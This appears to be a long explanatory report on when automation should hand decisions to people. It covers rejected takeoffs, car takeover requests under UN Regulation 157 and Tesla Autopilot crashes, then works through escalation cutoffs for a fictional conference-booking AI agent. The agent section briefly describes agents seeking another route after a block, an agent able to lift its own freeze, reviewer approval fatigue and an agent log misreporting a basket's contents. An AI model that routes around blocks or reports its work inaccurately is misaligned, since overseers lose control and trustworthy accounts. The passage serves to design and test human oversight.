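A simplified calculation with invented dollar figures shows why the answer changes. Suppose that 20% of alarms are false and that the computer stops the aircraft whenever an alarm sounds before V1. Suppose also that the pilot recognises every false alarm but hesitates 10% of the time. At low speed, an unnecessary stop causes a short delay and a late decision does little harm. Near V1, an unnecessary stop may ruin the brakes and tyres, but a late one may send the aircraft off the end of the runway.

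| | Far below V1 | Just below V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an unnecessary stop | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Average cost of hesitating | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Average cost per alarm if the computer decides | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Average cost per alarm if the pilot decides | $500 | $50,000 |

The pilot's judgement is equally good in both columns, but it is less useful near V1 because using it takes time, and the harm from that delay is a hundred times greater. Lemma 1 in the Electric Elves work rests on the same comparison between the harm from waiting and the benefit of a better decision.

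Just below V1, the computer has the advantage only if fewer than half of the alarms are false and pilots hesitate at least 4% of the time. Anyone who wanted to give a computer this authority would need to measure both rates during the high-speed part of the takeoff, since figures from calmer parts of the flight could be badly misleading.

### What simulator experiments found

*Response time to reject a takeoff* measured how quickly 16 professional pilots abandoned a takeoff in a simulator. They responded faster as the aircraft gained speed, but became much slower just before V1. This supports Inagaki's assumption about hesitation, although the study tested pilots individually. The paper recommended further work with whole crews, in which a second pilot might speed up or delay the decision.

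Making the alarm easier to interpret can help. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, tested a display that showed "Go" or "Abort" after an engine failure. It worked better than the conventional "Engine failure" message because the pilot no longer had to translate the message into an action.

According to Inagaki, the same research found that even with the clearer display, people decided less accurately than was possible when authority could pass between the pilot and the computer. He gives no accuracy figures, so it is hard to judge how much the computer helped.

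Laboratory studies of other tasks, reviewed by Inagaki, also suggest that whether the person or the computer should decide when to switch on automation depends on the situation. In a 1991 study, people managed a set of resources more efficiently when they made that choice themselves. A 1994 study found that it was better to let the computer choose if the workload could rise suddenly. A third study found that tired people were less likely to switch on automation even when they were supposed to.

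### Objections to giving the computer the decision

Many aviation researchers hold that a human must always have final authority over automation, partly because they are concerned about responsibility. If a computer stopped a takeoff because of a false alarm and passengers were hurt, the pilot would be in charge of the flight but would not have made the decision. Inagaki accepts that the principle is reasonable but doubts that it is always best. He argues that designers should settle the question with models and experiments.

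Another objection is that computers fail, through broken hardware, software errors or bad data. Pilots who know this may feel they have to watch the computer throughout the takeoff, which would add work at one of the busiest moments of the flight. Inagaki raises this problem himself. His model allows for false alarms from the sensor, but a fault in the computer that makes the decision would be a further risk.

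Some military aircraft already let a computer take over in an emergency, but give the pilot the first chance to act. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) describes a system for combat aircraft that warns the pilot to pull up when it predicts a crash into the ground. If the pilot doesn't respond strongly enough, the computer flies the escape manoeuvre itself.

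In 2002, two airliners collided over southern Germany. Their collision-avoidance systems, which could only advise the pilots, had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but both aircraft descended. An automatic manoeuvre might have prevented the collision, but it would also have removed the pilots' freedom to reject a mistaken instruction.

Near V1 there may be no time to warn the pilot and wait for a response. For such emergencies, Inagaki and two colleagues proposed adding a level 6.5 to the ten-level scale of automation. At this level the computer acts at once and tells the pilot what it is doing. The pilot can't veto the action in advance, but is less likely to be confused by it or to fight the controls.

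Other proposals leave the decision with the pilot and give them better information earlier. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Flight Test of Takeoff Performance Monitoring System* (1994) reported successful flights with a computer display that helps pilots monitor a takeoff and decide whether to abandon it. A pilot who can see the aircraft accelerating too slowly may be able to stop well before V1, when there is more time to think.

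Airliners also delay some alarms to spare pilots certain decisions. If an engine catches fire during takeoff, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft reaches a height such as 400 feet, or until a period such as 25 seconds has passed since V1. After V1 the pilot should normally continue the takeoff, so an earlier bell could do little except make them more likely to stop.

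## Self-driving cars that hand control back to the driver

An airline pilot has to keep watching the instruments while the autopilot flies, but some cars that drive themselves on motorways allow the driver to watch a film. When one of these cars can't continue, it has to get the driver's attention back before handing over control.

These cars drive themselves only under set conditions, such as on a motorway in reasonable weather. When the system detects that those conditions are ending, it uses light, sound or vibration to warn the driver to take the controls, which is called a takeover request. The system keeps driving in the meantime, and if the driver doesn't respond, it brings the car to a safe stop.

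The event is the point where the conditions for automated driving end, such as a motorway exit, and the risky action is driving past that point without a human driving. The car escalates by issuing a takeover request, and if the driver does not respond, it defaults to a safe stop. These cars generally use machine learning to recognise lanes and other vehicles, but fixed time limits govern the handover.

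### Cars that assist and cars that drive

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels. At level 2, the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and step in without waiting for a request. At level 3, the car watches the road, and the driver may do something else until a takeover request comes. A UN regulation on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, puts assistance systems at level 2 because they can perform only part of the driving. Tesla's Autopilot is a level 2 system.

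Level 3 cars have been on sale for some years. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, describes automated lane keeping as one of the first commercial systems to let drivers safely hand over control (*Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*). Robotaxis have no driver to hand control back to. Private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles, according to an International Energy Agency report cited by CTV News.

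### The time limits in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is the main international rule for handovers. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h.

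Under the regulation, when the car knows about an event in advance (a planned event), such as a motorway exit on its route, it must issue the takeover request early enough that it can stop before getting there if the driver never responds. For unplanned events, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck, and for failures in the system itself, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem.

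The car must intensify the warning within four seconds of the start of the request. It must wait at least ten seconds from the start of the request before beginning the safe stop, unless it has a severe failure, when it may begin immediately. During the stop, it should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop.

These limits determine the latest cutoff for a planned event. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the car covers 300 metres during the ten-second wait. Braking to a halt takes another 30/4 = 7.5 seconds and 30²/(2 × 4) = 112.5 metres. The request must therefore come at least 17.5 seconds, or about 413 metres, before the exit.

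| Time since the request | Distance to the exit | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 413 m | Warns the driver and turns off films or games on its screens |
| 4 seconds | 293 m | Intensifies the warning and adds vibration |
| 10 seconds | 113 m | Turns on the hazard lights and starts to brake |
| 17.5 seconds | 0 m | Stops |

A real system should request a takeover earlier than this. Under the regulation, a car may drive itself above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a safe stop to reach the hard shoulder, and it normally has to wait three seconds before starting to change lanes. When the event is an exit, an earlier request also barely inconveniences the driver, who only has to stop watching the film a few seconds sooner.

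Nobody can calculate a cutoff in advance for an unplanned event. If a car travelling at 30 metres per second detects a blocked lane 200 metres ahead, it will get there in less than seven seconds, before the ten-second wait is over. The regulation therefore requires the car to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane without relying on the driver, at any speed at which the system operates, and to brake as hard as necessary if a collision is imminent. The ten seconds give the driver time to take over while the car is still under control.

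The Electric Elves researchers would call this an ask-then-act strategy. Stopping is also risky, because other drivers don't expect a stationary car on a motorway. The regulation therefore requires the car to choose the stopping place that reduces the risk most, given the traffic and any faults.

### How long drivers take to respond

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 experiments that had 4,556 participants in total. They defined takeover time as the time from a request to take over, or the appearance of a hazard, to the driver's first response with the brake, steering wheel or a button. The average was 2.72 seconds.

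That figure is an average of 520 group averages, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.45. Individual drivers varied more than the groups did. The tasks also differed greatly between experiments. In one, people only had to brake when they saw a red stop sign, and they took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, they had a 60-second countdown and took nearly 20 seconds.

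Zhang and colleagues also collected experiments that changed one condition at a time:

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available, compared with less | +1.35 seconds |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and doing nothing else | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 seconds |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 seconds |
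| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 second |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a light alone | −1.41 seconds |

The results for closed eyes, traffic and the type of warning each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of a handheld device is better established, though its size is uncertain. In a statistical model that adjusted for other differences between experiments, holding a device added only about half a second in a typical urgent case. One likely reason for the delay is that people have to put the device down and move their arms, which can take longer than noticing and understanding the warning. The researchers found no consistent effect of age.

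Drivers who have more time often use it to check the mirrors and adjust their seat before taking over, so a longer average takeover time isn't necessarily a bad sign. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found average takeover times of 1.14 seconds when drivers had three seconds and 3.04 seconds when they had seven. The time left over still roughly doubled, from about 1.9 seconds to 4.

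The experiments date from 2000 to 2018, before Regulation 157 existed, and only five took place in a real car. People may respond more slowly in a simulator because it poses no danger, but many participants took over several times in one session, and practice made them faster. The averages also left out people who never responded. A driver who gets a takeover request for the first time in months may well be slower than these averages.

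### Why the slowest drivers matter most

At 30 metres per second, a one-second warning gives the driver 30 metres, and a ten-second warning gives them 300. If a stationary truck is 30 metres ahead when the warning starts and the car leaves all the braking to the driver, a driver who takes the average 2.72 seconds to respond would hit the truck before touching the brake.

With ten seconds, the result depends heavily on how slow the driver is:

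| Driver's response time | Distance left to the truck | Braking needed to stop in time |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 seconds | 218 m | 2.1 m/s² (gentle) |
| 5 seconds | 150 m | 3 m/s² |
| 7 seconds | 90 m | 5 m/s² |
| 8 seconds | 60 m | 7.5 m/s² (close to the limit on a dry road) |
| 9 seconds | 30 m | 15 m/s² (impossible for an ordinary car) |

The danger here comes from the few drivers who take more than eight seconds. Making the average driver half a second faster would make little difference, because that driver already has plenty of time. If 990 of 1,000 drivers take 2.5 seconds and the other ten take 15, the average is about 2.6 seconds, but the ten slow drivers crash. If all 1,000 took four seconds, nobody would crash, even though the average would be longer. For the same reason, the break-even formula uses the chance of a late repair rather than the average repair time.

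Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer average also tended to have a wider spread, so averages give some information about slow drivers. But they warn that accidents may come from extreme cases, rarer than one in 100,000, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and they say their data can't establish a safe warning time. Of two earlier reviews they describe, one judged less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and the other considered ten seconds adequate.

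It is better to detect a sleeping driver before the car needs them. Regulation 157 requires the car to monitor the driver throughout the journey. The car must give a warning if it has not detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request. With the ten-second wait that follows, 55 seconds can pass before a car with a sleeping driver starts to stop, and at 30 metres per second it travels 1,650 metres in that time. This is soon enough for an exit several kilometres away, but the car would have to deal with a sudden blockage by itself.

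The safe stop protects drivers who still respond too slowly, but it will happen fairly often if many people use these cars. If 100,000 cars each request two handovers a day, and one request in 1,000 goes unanswered for ten seconds, there would be 200 stops a day, and even a small risk from each stop would add up.

### Hands on the wheel and attention to the road

Takeover time is how long a driver takes to first act, and in several of the experiments a two-degree turn of the steering wheel counted as acting. Drivers can turn the wheel that far before they know what is in the next lane. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which drivers under pressure responded quickly but dangerously, by braking or steering too hard, so a short takeover time can be a sign of a dangerous response.

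Crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot provide some of the clearest evidence that a driver can hold the wheel without paying attention to the road. In August 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Teslas that had struck emergency vehicles stopped at the scene of earlier accidents. By June 2022 it had identified 16 crashes, including some with road maintenance vehicles.

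NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that, in crashes where video was available, drivers could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds before impact. In all eleven crashes with more detailed data, the car recorded the driver's hands on the wheel, yet no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. Nine of these cars gave no alert about the driver's attention until the last minute before the crash. Most of these drivers seem to have satisfied Tesla's check, which detected hands on the wheel, without noticing a stationary vehicle ahead.

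### Autopilot's last second

The same document's more widely noticed finding was that, on average in the 16 crashes, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels less than 30 metres in that time.

NHTSA counted all 16 as crashes involving Autopilot. It did not say why the system gave up control or that doing so caused the crashes, and it did not conclude, as some people have, that Autopilot switched itself off to avoid blame. The figure is an average, so it doesn't give the timing of any particular crash. The agency had not yet found a defect, but it upgraded its investigation. Fortune (2022) reported that the investigation now covered 830,000 vehicles, almost every Tesla sold in the United States since the start of the 2014 model year.

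Autopilot differs from a level 3 system because its driver is supposed to be watching the whole time. In principle, the driver is already in charge, so a late switch-off doesn't change their role. But if the driver has stopped paying attention, a second is too short to recover, and the switch-off only changes who is nominally driving at the moment of impact. Regulation 157 forbids level 3 systems from switching themselves off in this way, even when they may be unable to prevent a collision.

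In December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled all its models equipped with any version of Autopilot. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) summarises Tesla's filing, in which the company concluded that Autopilot's controls may in certain circumstances be insufficient for a system that needs constant human supervision. This is a significant concession about keeping drivers attentive, but it doesn't address when Autopilot switches off.

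NHTSA had by then reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or not relevant, or the evidence was inconclusive. In 211 others, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and 13 of these crashes were fatal. Investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact in 59 of them, including 19 in which it was visible for ten seconds or more. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot, before the recall, had a safety defect because its design did not keep drivers engaged enough, and attentive drivers could have avoided many of the crashes.

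Tesla has defended its safety record with crash rates. Green Car Reports quotes a company statement that Teslas driven without Autopilot had one crash per 1.59 million miles, compared with one per 484,000 miles for all American cars. The two rates may cover different kinds of crashes. According to NHTSA, Tesla mostly learns of crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of crashes reported to the police involve an airbag. If the national figure covers all police-reported crashes, the comparable rate would be one airbag crash per 2.7 million miles, which is better than Tesla's.

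### The next UN rules

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. They include Regulation 185, which covers both cars that need a driver to take over on request and cars that never do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the automated systems in these cars must drive at least as well as a competent human.

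Regulation 185 is not yet in force but should take effect at the end of January 2027. Under the treaty procedure, countries have six months to object from 30 July, the date of the notice from the United Nations (2026), and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected it to take effect within about a month. The United States, Canada and China are not parties to the treaty, but they backed an identical set of rules under a second one.

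The new regulation gives manufacturers more freedom in how they prove safety. According to a meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), it relies more on audits of the manufacturer, a documented safety argument and monitoring on the road than on strict pass-fail tests. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an article by a vehicle security company, says a car that needs a driver must check whether the driver is ready before handing over control, and move to a safe state if the driver doesn't respond.

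GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises proposals to tighten the handover rules, which Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway made in October with the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group. One would make the car turn off films and similar activities when the handover starts, which Regulation 157 already requires. Another would let the car warn the driver of a coming handover without starting it. Before a motorway exit, for example, the car could give the driver a minute's notice to finish an email. None of these proposals has yet become part of the regulation.

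### What a valid handover requires

A handover is valid only if the driver has enough time to complete it. When there is too little time, the October proposals would require the car to make a safe stop without attempting a handover. This would avoid the worst outcome, in which the car gives control to a driver who can't yet take over. Engineers would have to test distracted drivers in real cars and base the minimum time on the slower responses.

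The car also has to keep control until it has evidence that the driver is ready, because a driver who lets a request time out has not accepted control. Under Regulation 157, if the driver takes the wheel in response to a request, the car must confirm that they are attentive before it gives up control. Looking at the road or the mirrors counts as being attentive, as does turning the head towards the driving task. This is better than only checking for hands on the wheel, although a driver can look at a truck without realising that it is stationary.

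The October proposals go further by requiring the driver to be in a position to use the controls and to have shown an appropriate response to the handover. An appropriate response will be hard to define because an attentive driver on an empty, straight road may need to do almost nothing, and a sleepy driver could respond the same way.

Drivers also need to know that they have taken over. In 55 of the crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, the driver appeared to have switched off Autopilot's steering by accident while its speed control stayed on. The car kept moving at a steady speed, so an inattentive driver had little sign that nobody was steering. In 43 of the 55, the crash came less than five seconds later. Regulation 157 reduces this risk by requiring a signal when the system switches off and forbidding it from changing automatically to a lesser form of continuous assistance.

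Another October proposal would replace the sudden switch with a gradual one. The car would reduce its steering and braking as the driver took over, and could increase them again if the car became unsafe. That would help a driver who grabs the wheel too hard after waking up. But it could work against a driver who swerves to avoid something the car's sensors missed, so the car would need a reliable way to tell a panicked movement from a justified one.

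## Setting and testing a cutoff for an event-booking agent: a worked example

A UN regulation gives drivers ten seconds to answer a takeover request. Nobody has set a similar figure for AI agents that book conferences, so an organiser who uses one has to work out its cutoffs from their own records. The agent in this example is fictional, and its error rates, repair times and costs are illustrative. It works on the 200-person conference from the catering example and can change catering numbers, move sessions between rooms, message guests and cancel suppliers.

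### A cutoff for each action

| Action | Error rate | Mean repair time | Cost if repaired in time | Cost if not | Resulting cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change catering numbers | 2% | 10 hours | $50 | $5,000 | 24 hours |
| Move a session to another room | 1% | 4 hours | $20 | $3,000 | 4.5 hours |
| Send a message to guests | 3% | 1 hour | $5 | $200 | None |
| Cancel a supplier | 3% | 24 hours | $400 | $12,000 | Always ask |

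A review costs $10 in every row, and the cutoffs come from the break-even formula with exponential repair times. Guest messages need no cutoff because even if nobody corrected a mistake, the average cost would be 3% of $200, or $6 a message. Cancelling a supplier always needs a person because rebooking costs $400 even when somebody spots the error at once, and 3% of $400 is $12, more than the cost of a review. A single 24-hour cutoff for the whole agent would suit only the catering.

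### Estimating the inputs

The error rate should come from the agent's own log. Suppose the organiser checks 200 past catering changes and finds four mistakes. That is 2%, but with so few mistakes the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 5%, so the cutoff could be anywhere from 9 to 35 hours. A published accuracy score for the underlying model is a poor substitute. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points, yet to reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

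Repair times are easy to underestimate, because errors that nobody fixed have no repair time to record. Suppose the log shows ten errors. People fixed eight of them after an average of 10 hours, and the other two were still there when the conference opened, 48 hours after the agent made them. The usual estimate of the mean for an exponential distribution divides the total time that all ten errors went unfixed (176 hours) by the number of repairs (eight), which gives 22 hours. Using 22 hours instead of 10 moves the catering cutoff from 24 hours to 53.

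Timing each stage of a repair separately also helps, because it shows which stage is slow. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. A faster monitor would hardly have shortened this repair. For catering, the slow stage might be reaching the caterer by phone.

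A more thorough review costs more. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave an AI reviewer draft statements with planted errors and limited how many lines of the company's accounts it could look up. The reviewer caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The test used only 25 faulty drafts at each limit and isn't direct evidence about people, but a person given $10 worth of time probably also makes only a partial check. The organiser should therefore measure both the cost of a review and the share of errors it catches.

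### The caterer's own deadline

So far the caterer has accepted changes right up to the conference. Suppose instead that it closes the order 48 hours before. After that, nobody can correct a mistake in the order.

| Time before the conference | Chance of repair if the caterer never closes the order | Chance of repair with a 48-hour deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 96 hours | almost 100% | 99% |
| 72 hours | 99.9% | 91% |
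| 60 hours | 99.8% | 70% |
| 50 hours | 99.3% | 18% |
| 48 hours | 99.2% | 0% |

The chance of repair falls from 91% to zero in a single day, so the cutoff should be set relative to the caterer's deadline. This puts it 24 hours before that deadline and 72 hours before the conference. The original cutoff, 24 hours before the conference, would block nothing because the caterer would have closed the order a day earlier.

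Some suppliers accept late changes for a fee, which makes errors more expensive to fix. If the caterer charges $500, fixing an error after the deadline costs $550, and 2% of $550 is $11. A review costs less than that, so a person should decide every change after the deadline.

### When nobody answers

The 24-hour cutoff also assumes that somebody always answers. To drop that assumption, suppose that the caterer again takes changes until the start, and that the organiser's response times are exponential with a mean of 2 hours. If nobody answers, the default is to leave the order alone. That costs $300 on average, because the organiser has to buy food at the last minute for guests who aren't in the order. The chance of no answer within t hours is e^(−t/2), so the average costs are

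asking: 10 + 300e^(−t/2)

acting alone: 1 + 99e^(−t/10).

| Time left | Agent acts alone | Agent asks, mean response 2 hours | Agent asks, mean response 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | $1.81 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 24 hours | $9.98 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 12 hours | $30.82 | $10.74 | $10.00 |
| 6 hours | $55.33 | $24.94 | $10.00 |
| 3.1 hours | $73.61 | $73.67 | $10.00 |
| 1 hour | $90.58 | $191.96 | $15.49 |
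| 10 minutes | $98.36 | $286.01 | $164.03 |

When the mean response time is 2 hours, asking a person is better than letting the agent act only between about 24 hours and about 3.1 hours before the conference. Closer to the conference than that, too many requests go unanswered, and blocking the agent does more harm than its errors would. If a person on call responds in 15 minutes on average, the lower limit falls from 3.1 hours to about 19 minutes.

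Requests that nobody ever answers do more damage than slow replies. If one request in ten goes to a phone that is switched off, asking costs at least $40, no matter how early the agent asks. If replies to the other requests take 2 hours on average, asking is worthwhile only between about 8.3 and 5.3 hours before the conference. Passing unanswered requests to a second reviewer would restore most of the hours lost from this window, provided that reviewer's phone is on.

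### Covering the last three hours

Paying somebody to be on call is the most direct solution. An hour before the conference, asking that person costs about $75 less than letting the agent act alone. If the morning shift costs $150, it breaks even after two such requests. A cheaper option is to send each request to two people who each take 2 hours on average. If they respond independently, the first answer takes an hour on average and the lower limit falls to about 1 hour 20 minutes. In practice, each may assume the other is dealing with it.

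The organiser can also reduce the cost of an unanswered request. If the venue's café agrees in advance to feed up to ten guests who have no meal, that cost falls from $300 to $80. Asking then never costs more than $90, while letting the agent act alone costs up to $100, so the lower limit disappears. The café couldn't feed 200 people, so the agent's worst mistakes would still cost about as much.

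The last option is to let the agent make the change itself if nobody has answered by the final moment. This costs $100 on average, compared with $300 for leaving the order alone, and moves the lower limit to about 16 minutes without extra staff. Electric Elves used the same ask-then-act strategy, and its agents sometimes fell back on bad rules after a timeout, so the organiser should allow this option only for small changes.

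The same default would be a mistake for supplier cancellations. A last-minute cancellation without review costs $360 on average (3% of $12,000). If keeping an unwanted florist costs $200, the agent should leave the booking in place. According to AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, the safe fallback is typically to block the operation, which suits the florist cancellation but not the missing meals.

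A time limit copied from a software example may also be too short for an organiser. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, a guide from a company that makes workflow software, shows an agent that cancels a risky action if nobody approves it within five minutes. An organiser with a mean response time of 2 hours would answer only 4% of requests that quickly, and even the person on call would answer only 28%. The limit should expire just before the default becomes impossible, for example at the last minute when the caterer can still add a meal.

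### Queues of requests

Response times get longer when requests pile up. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, uses a standard formula for the average wait before somebody starts on a request:

wait = P / (nμ − λ),

where P is the chance that a new request has to wait at all, n is the number of people on call, μ is how many requests each can handle in an hour, and λ is how many arrive in an hour.

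A person who needs ten minutes per request can handle six an hour. If requests arrive at an average of three an hour, the average wait is ten minutes. At 5.4 an hour, which might happen if one person covers several conferences, the wait is 90 minutes, and the person on call is hardly faster than the organiser. A second person would cut the wait to less than three minutes. *SARC* therefore argues for choosing the escalation rule and the staffing together. An earlier cutoff or a longer list of risky actions creates more requests, which slows the response to all of them.

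The formula assumes that requests arrive at a steady rate, but they come in a rush when something goes wrong. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 alerts at a company whose staff review about 50 a week. At that rate the backlog would take almost two years to clear. A conference can have a similar rush when a speaker cancels and the agent requests changes to four rooms, the lunch and 200 guests' schedules at once.

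The order in which the person answers requests also matters. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* proves that no score calculated separately for each request always gives the best order. In its example, task A is urgent, but its agent will probably find the missing information in existing records. Task B is less urgent, but its agent probably won't find what it needs. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. Once a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, they should answer B first, because A's agent will probably solve its own problem and leave the person free for the third. In simulations, the paper's method for weighing such interactions reduced losses by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules. When no agent can find its own answer or do anything else while it waits, the person should first answer the request whose delay would cause the greatest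 loss.

Sending fewer requests is often easier than adding people. According to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), Alibaba assigns a human supervisor to each AI customer-service chat. Supervisors can't follow every chat, so software escalates those at high risk of failing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants to limit escalation to uncertain or high-impact actions, and that Anthropic and Perplexity call approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

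### Reviewers who approve almost everything

The best measurement of that fatigue comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

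Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, and the testers had no code of their own at risk. An organiser would probably be more careful with their own conference. But if the organiser caught only 13.6% of mistakes, asking would be worth $10 only in the last 3.1 hours. A person with a mean response time of 2 hours is unlikely to answer in time then, so there would be no point at which asking was worthwhile.

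*Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates a reviewer who starts to tire after 25 requests. Escalating all 125 test actions to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating only the riskiest 64% let 42% through. The paper assumes how quickly the reviewer tires, so the exact percentages mean little, but Anthropic's testers did get worse as requests accumulated.

Part of the problem is that requests don't always show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. Of those 105, 80 involved a user who had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved a request that showed a command without making its effect clear. A request to the organiser should therefore read "vegetarian meals: 24 now, 14 after this change", with the number of vegetarian guests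 on the registration list beside it.

That last figure needs to come from a source other than the agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes people supervising an agent that used a web browser. One participant asked for garlic puffs and fries with a pizza. The agent's log listed three items in the basket and the participant believed it, but the basket held two. The researchers later designed a clearer display, and the 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a similar result from 36 people overseeing a coding agent, who ran generic checks and confidently missed hidden defects.

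Grouping changes together may help. According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it proposes. The gap suggests that people read the plans, though plans may also contain more to disagree with. The catering agent could submit one complete order for approval at the cutoff and then ask only about exceptions.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and having them keep their own skills in practice. It also notes that people agree with an AI system more readily when they see its answer before forming their own, so the organiser could write down the expected headcount before opening the agent's request.

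A run of 50 approvals alone doesn't justify relaxing the cutoff, because it may mean either that the agent is reliable or that the organiser is approving requests without reading them. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time.

### Testing the rule before relying on it

The easiest way to test the cutoff is to replay past conferences. Suppose the records of 12 conferences contain 600 catering changes and 12 errors, four of which were still uncorrected when the guests arrived. If three of those four were made in the last 24 hours before the event, the cutoff is in about the right place. If most were made a week before, people are failing to notice them, and moving the cutoff by a few hours won't help. The organiser should set the cutoff using the first eight conferences and check it on the last four, so that the test uses events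 that didn't influence the choice.

The next step is to run the rule at live conferences without enforcing it. The software lets every change through but records the ones it would have blocked. This shows how many requests to expect, and at what hours, before anybody has to answer them. It can't show how the agent behaves when a change is blocked. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents, by design, look for another route after a refusal. An agent that can't change the order might email the caterer instead, so the organiser also needs a rehearsal with real blocks and a dummy supplier.

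Date handling needs its own tests. One obvious case is a conference in Lisbon with an organiser in New York. Another is a conference that starts at 9 a.m. on the Sunday when European clocks go back. A 24-hour cutoff then falls at 10 a.m. on Saturday, because 9 a.m. on Saturday is 25 hours before the start.

The organiser should then test changing the event date. If the organiser moves the conference from Thursday morning to Wednesday morning at noon on Tuesday, the freeze should begin immediately and apply to changes already in the queue. Requests still waiting for an answer need new time limits. If the conference is postponed by a week, the software should lift the freeze only after somebody confirms that the caterer has moved its deadline too. An agent that can edit the conference date can also lift its own freeze, even by accident, so changing the date should be on the list of risky actions.

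The people on call need unannounced drills, including some at seven on a Sunday morning. If response times are exponential with a mean of 15 minutes, about one drill in 20 should take longer than 45 minutes. Several in 20 would mean that the estimate is too optimistic. Some requests should go unanswered on purpose to check that the default takes effect, as Temporal's guide suggests for its own example. The organiser can also restart the server while a request is waiting, to check that the time limit still applies.

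A drill should also establish whether the person is allowed to say no. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026) has published a checklist on human oversight, summarised by the law firm DLA Piper, which includes whether operators have the authority to override or suspend the system. EDPS accepts lighter arrangements for lower-risk cases, which would normally include a lunch booking.

### How many errors to plant

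A drill measures how fast people respond, but the organiser has to plant mistakes to learn whether people catch them. Pistillo and colleagues point to established versions of this test. American airport screeners see fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the examiners already know. The researchers found no published test of the people who review alerts from AI companies' monitoring systems.

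For a margin of error of d at 95% confidence, the number of planted errors needed is roughly

n = 1.96² × f(1 − f) / d²,

where f is the share that reviewers catch. The product f(1 − f) is largest when f is one half, so 96 planted errors are enough for a margin of 10 percentage points whatever the catch rate, and 384 for a margin of 5.

The organiser may not need that much precision. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of the planted errors. The table shows the plausible range for their true catch rate and the resulting catering cutoffs, assuming somebody always answers. The range comes from the Wilson method, which is more reliable for small samples.

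| Errors planted | Errors caught | Plausible catch rate | Resulting cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 40% to 89% | 14 to 23 hours |
| 20 | 14 | 48% to 85% | 16 to 22 hours |
| 50 | 35 | 56% to 81% | 18 to 22 hours |
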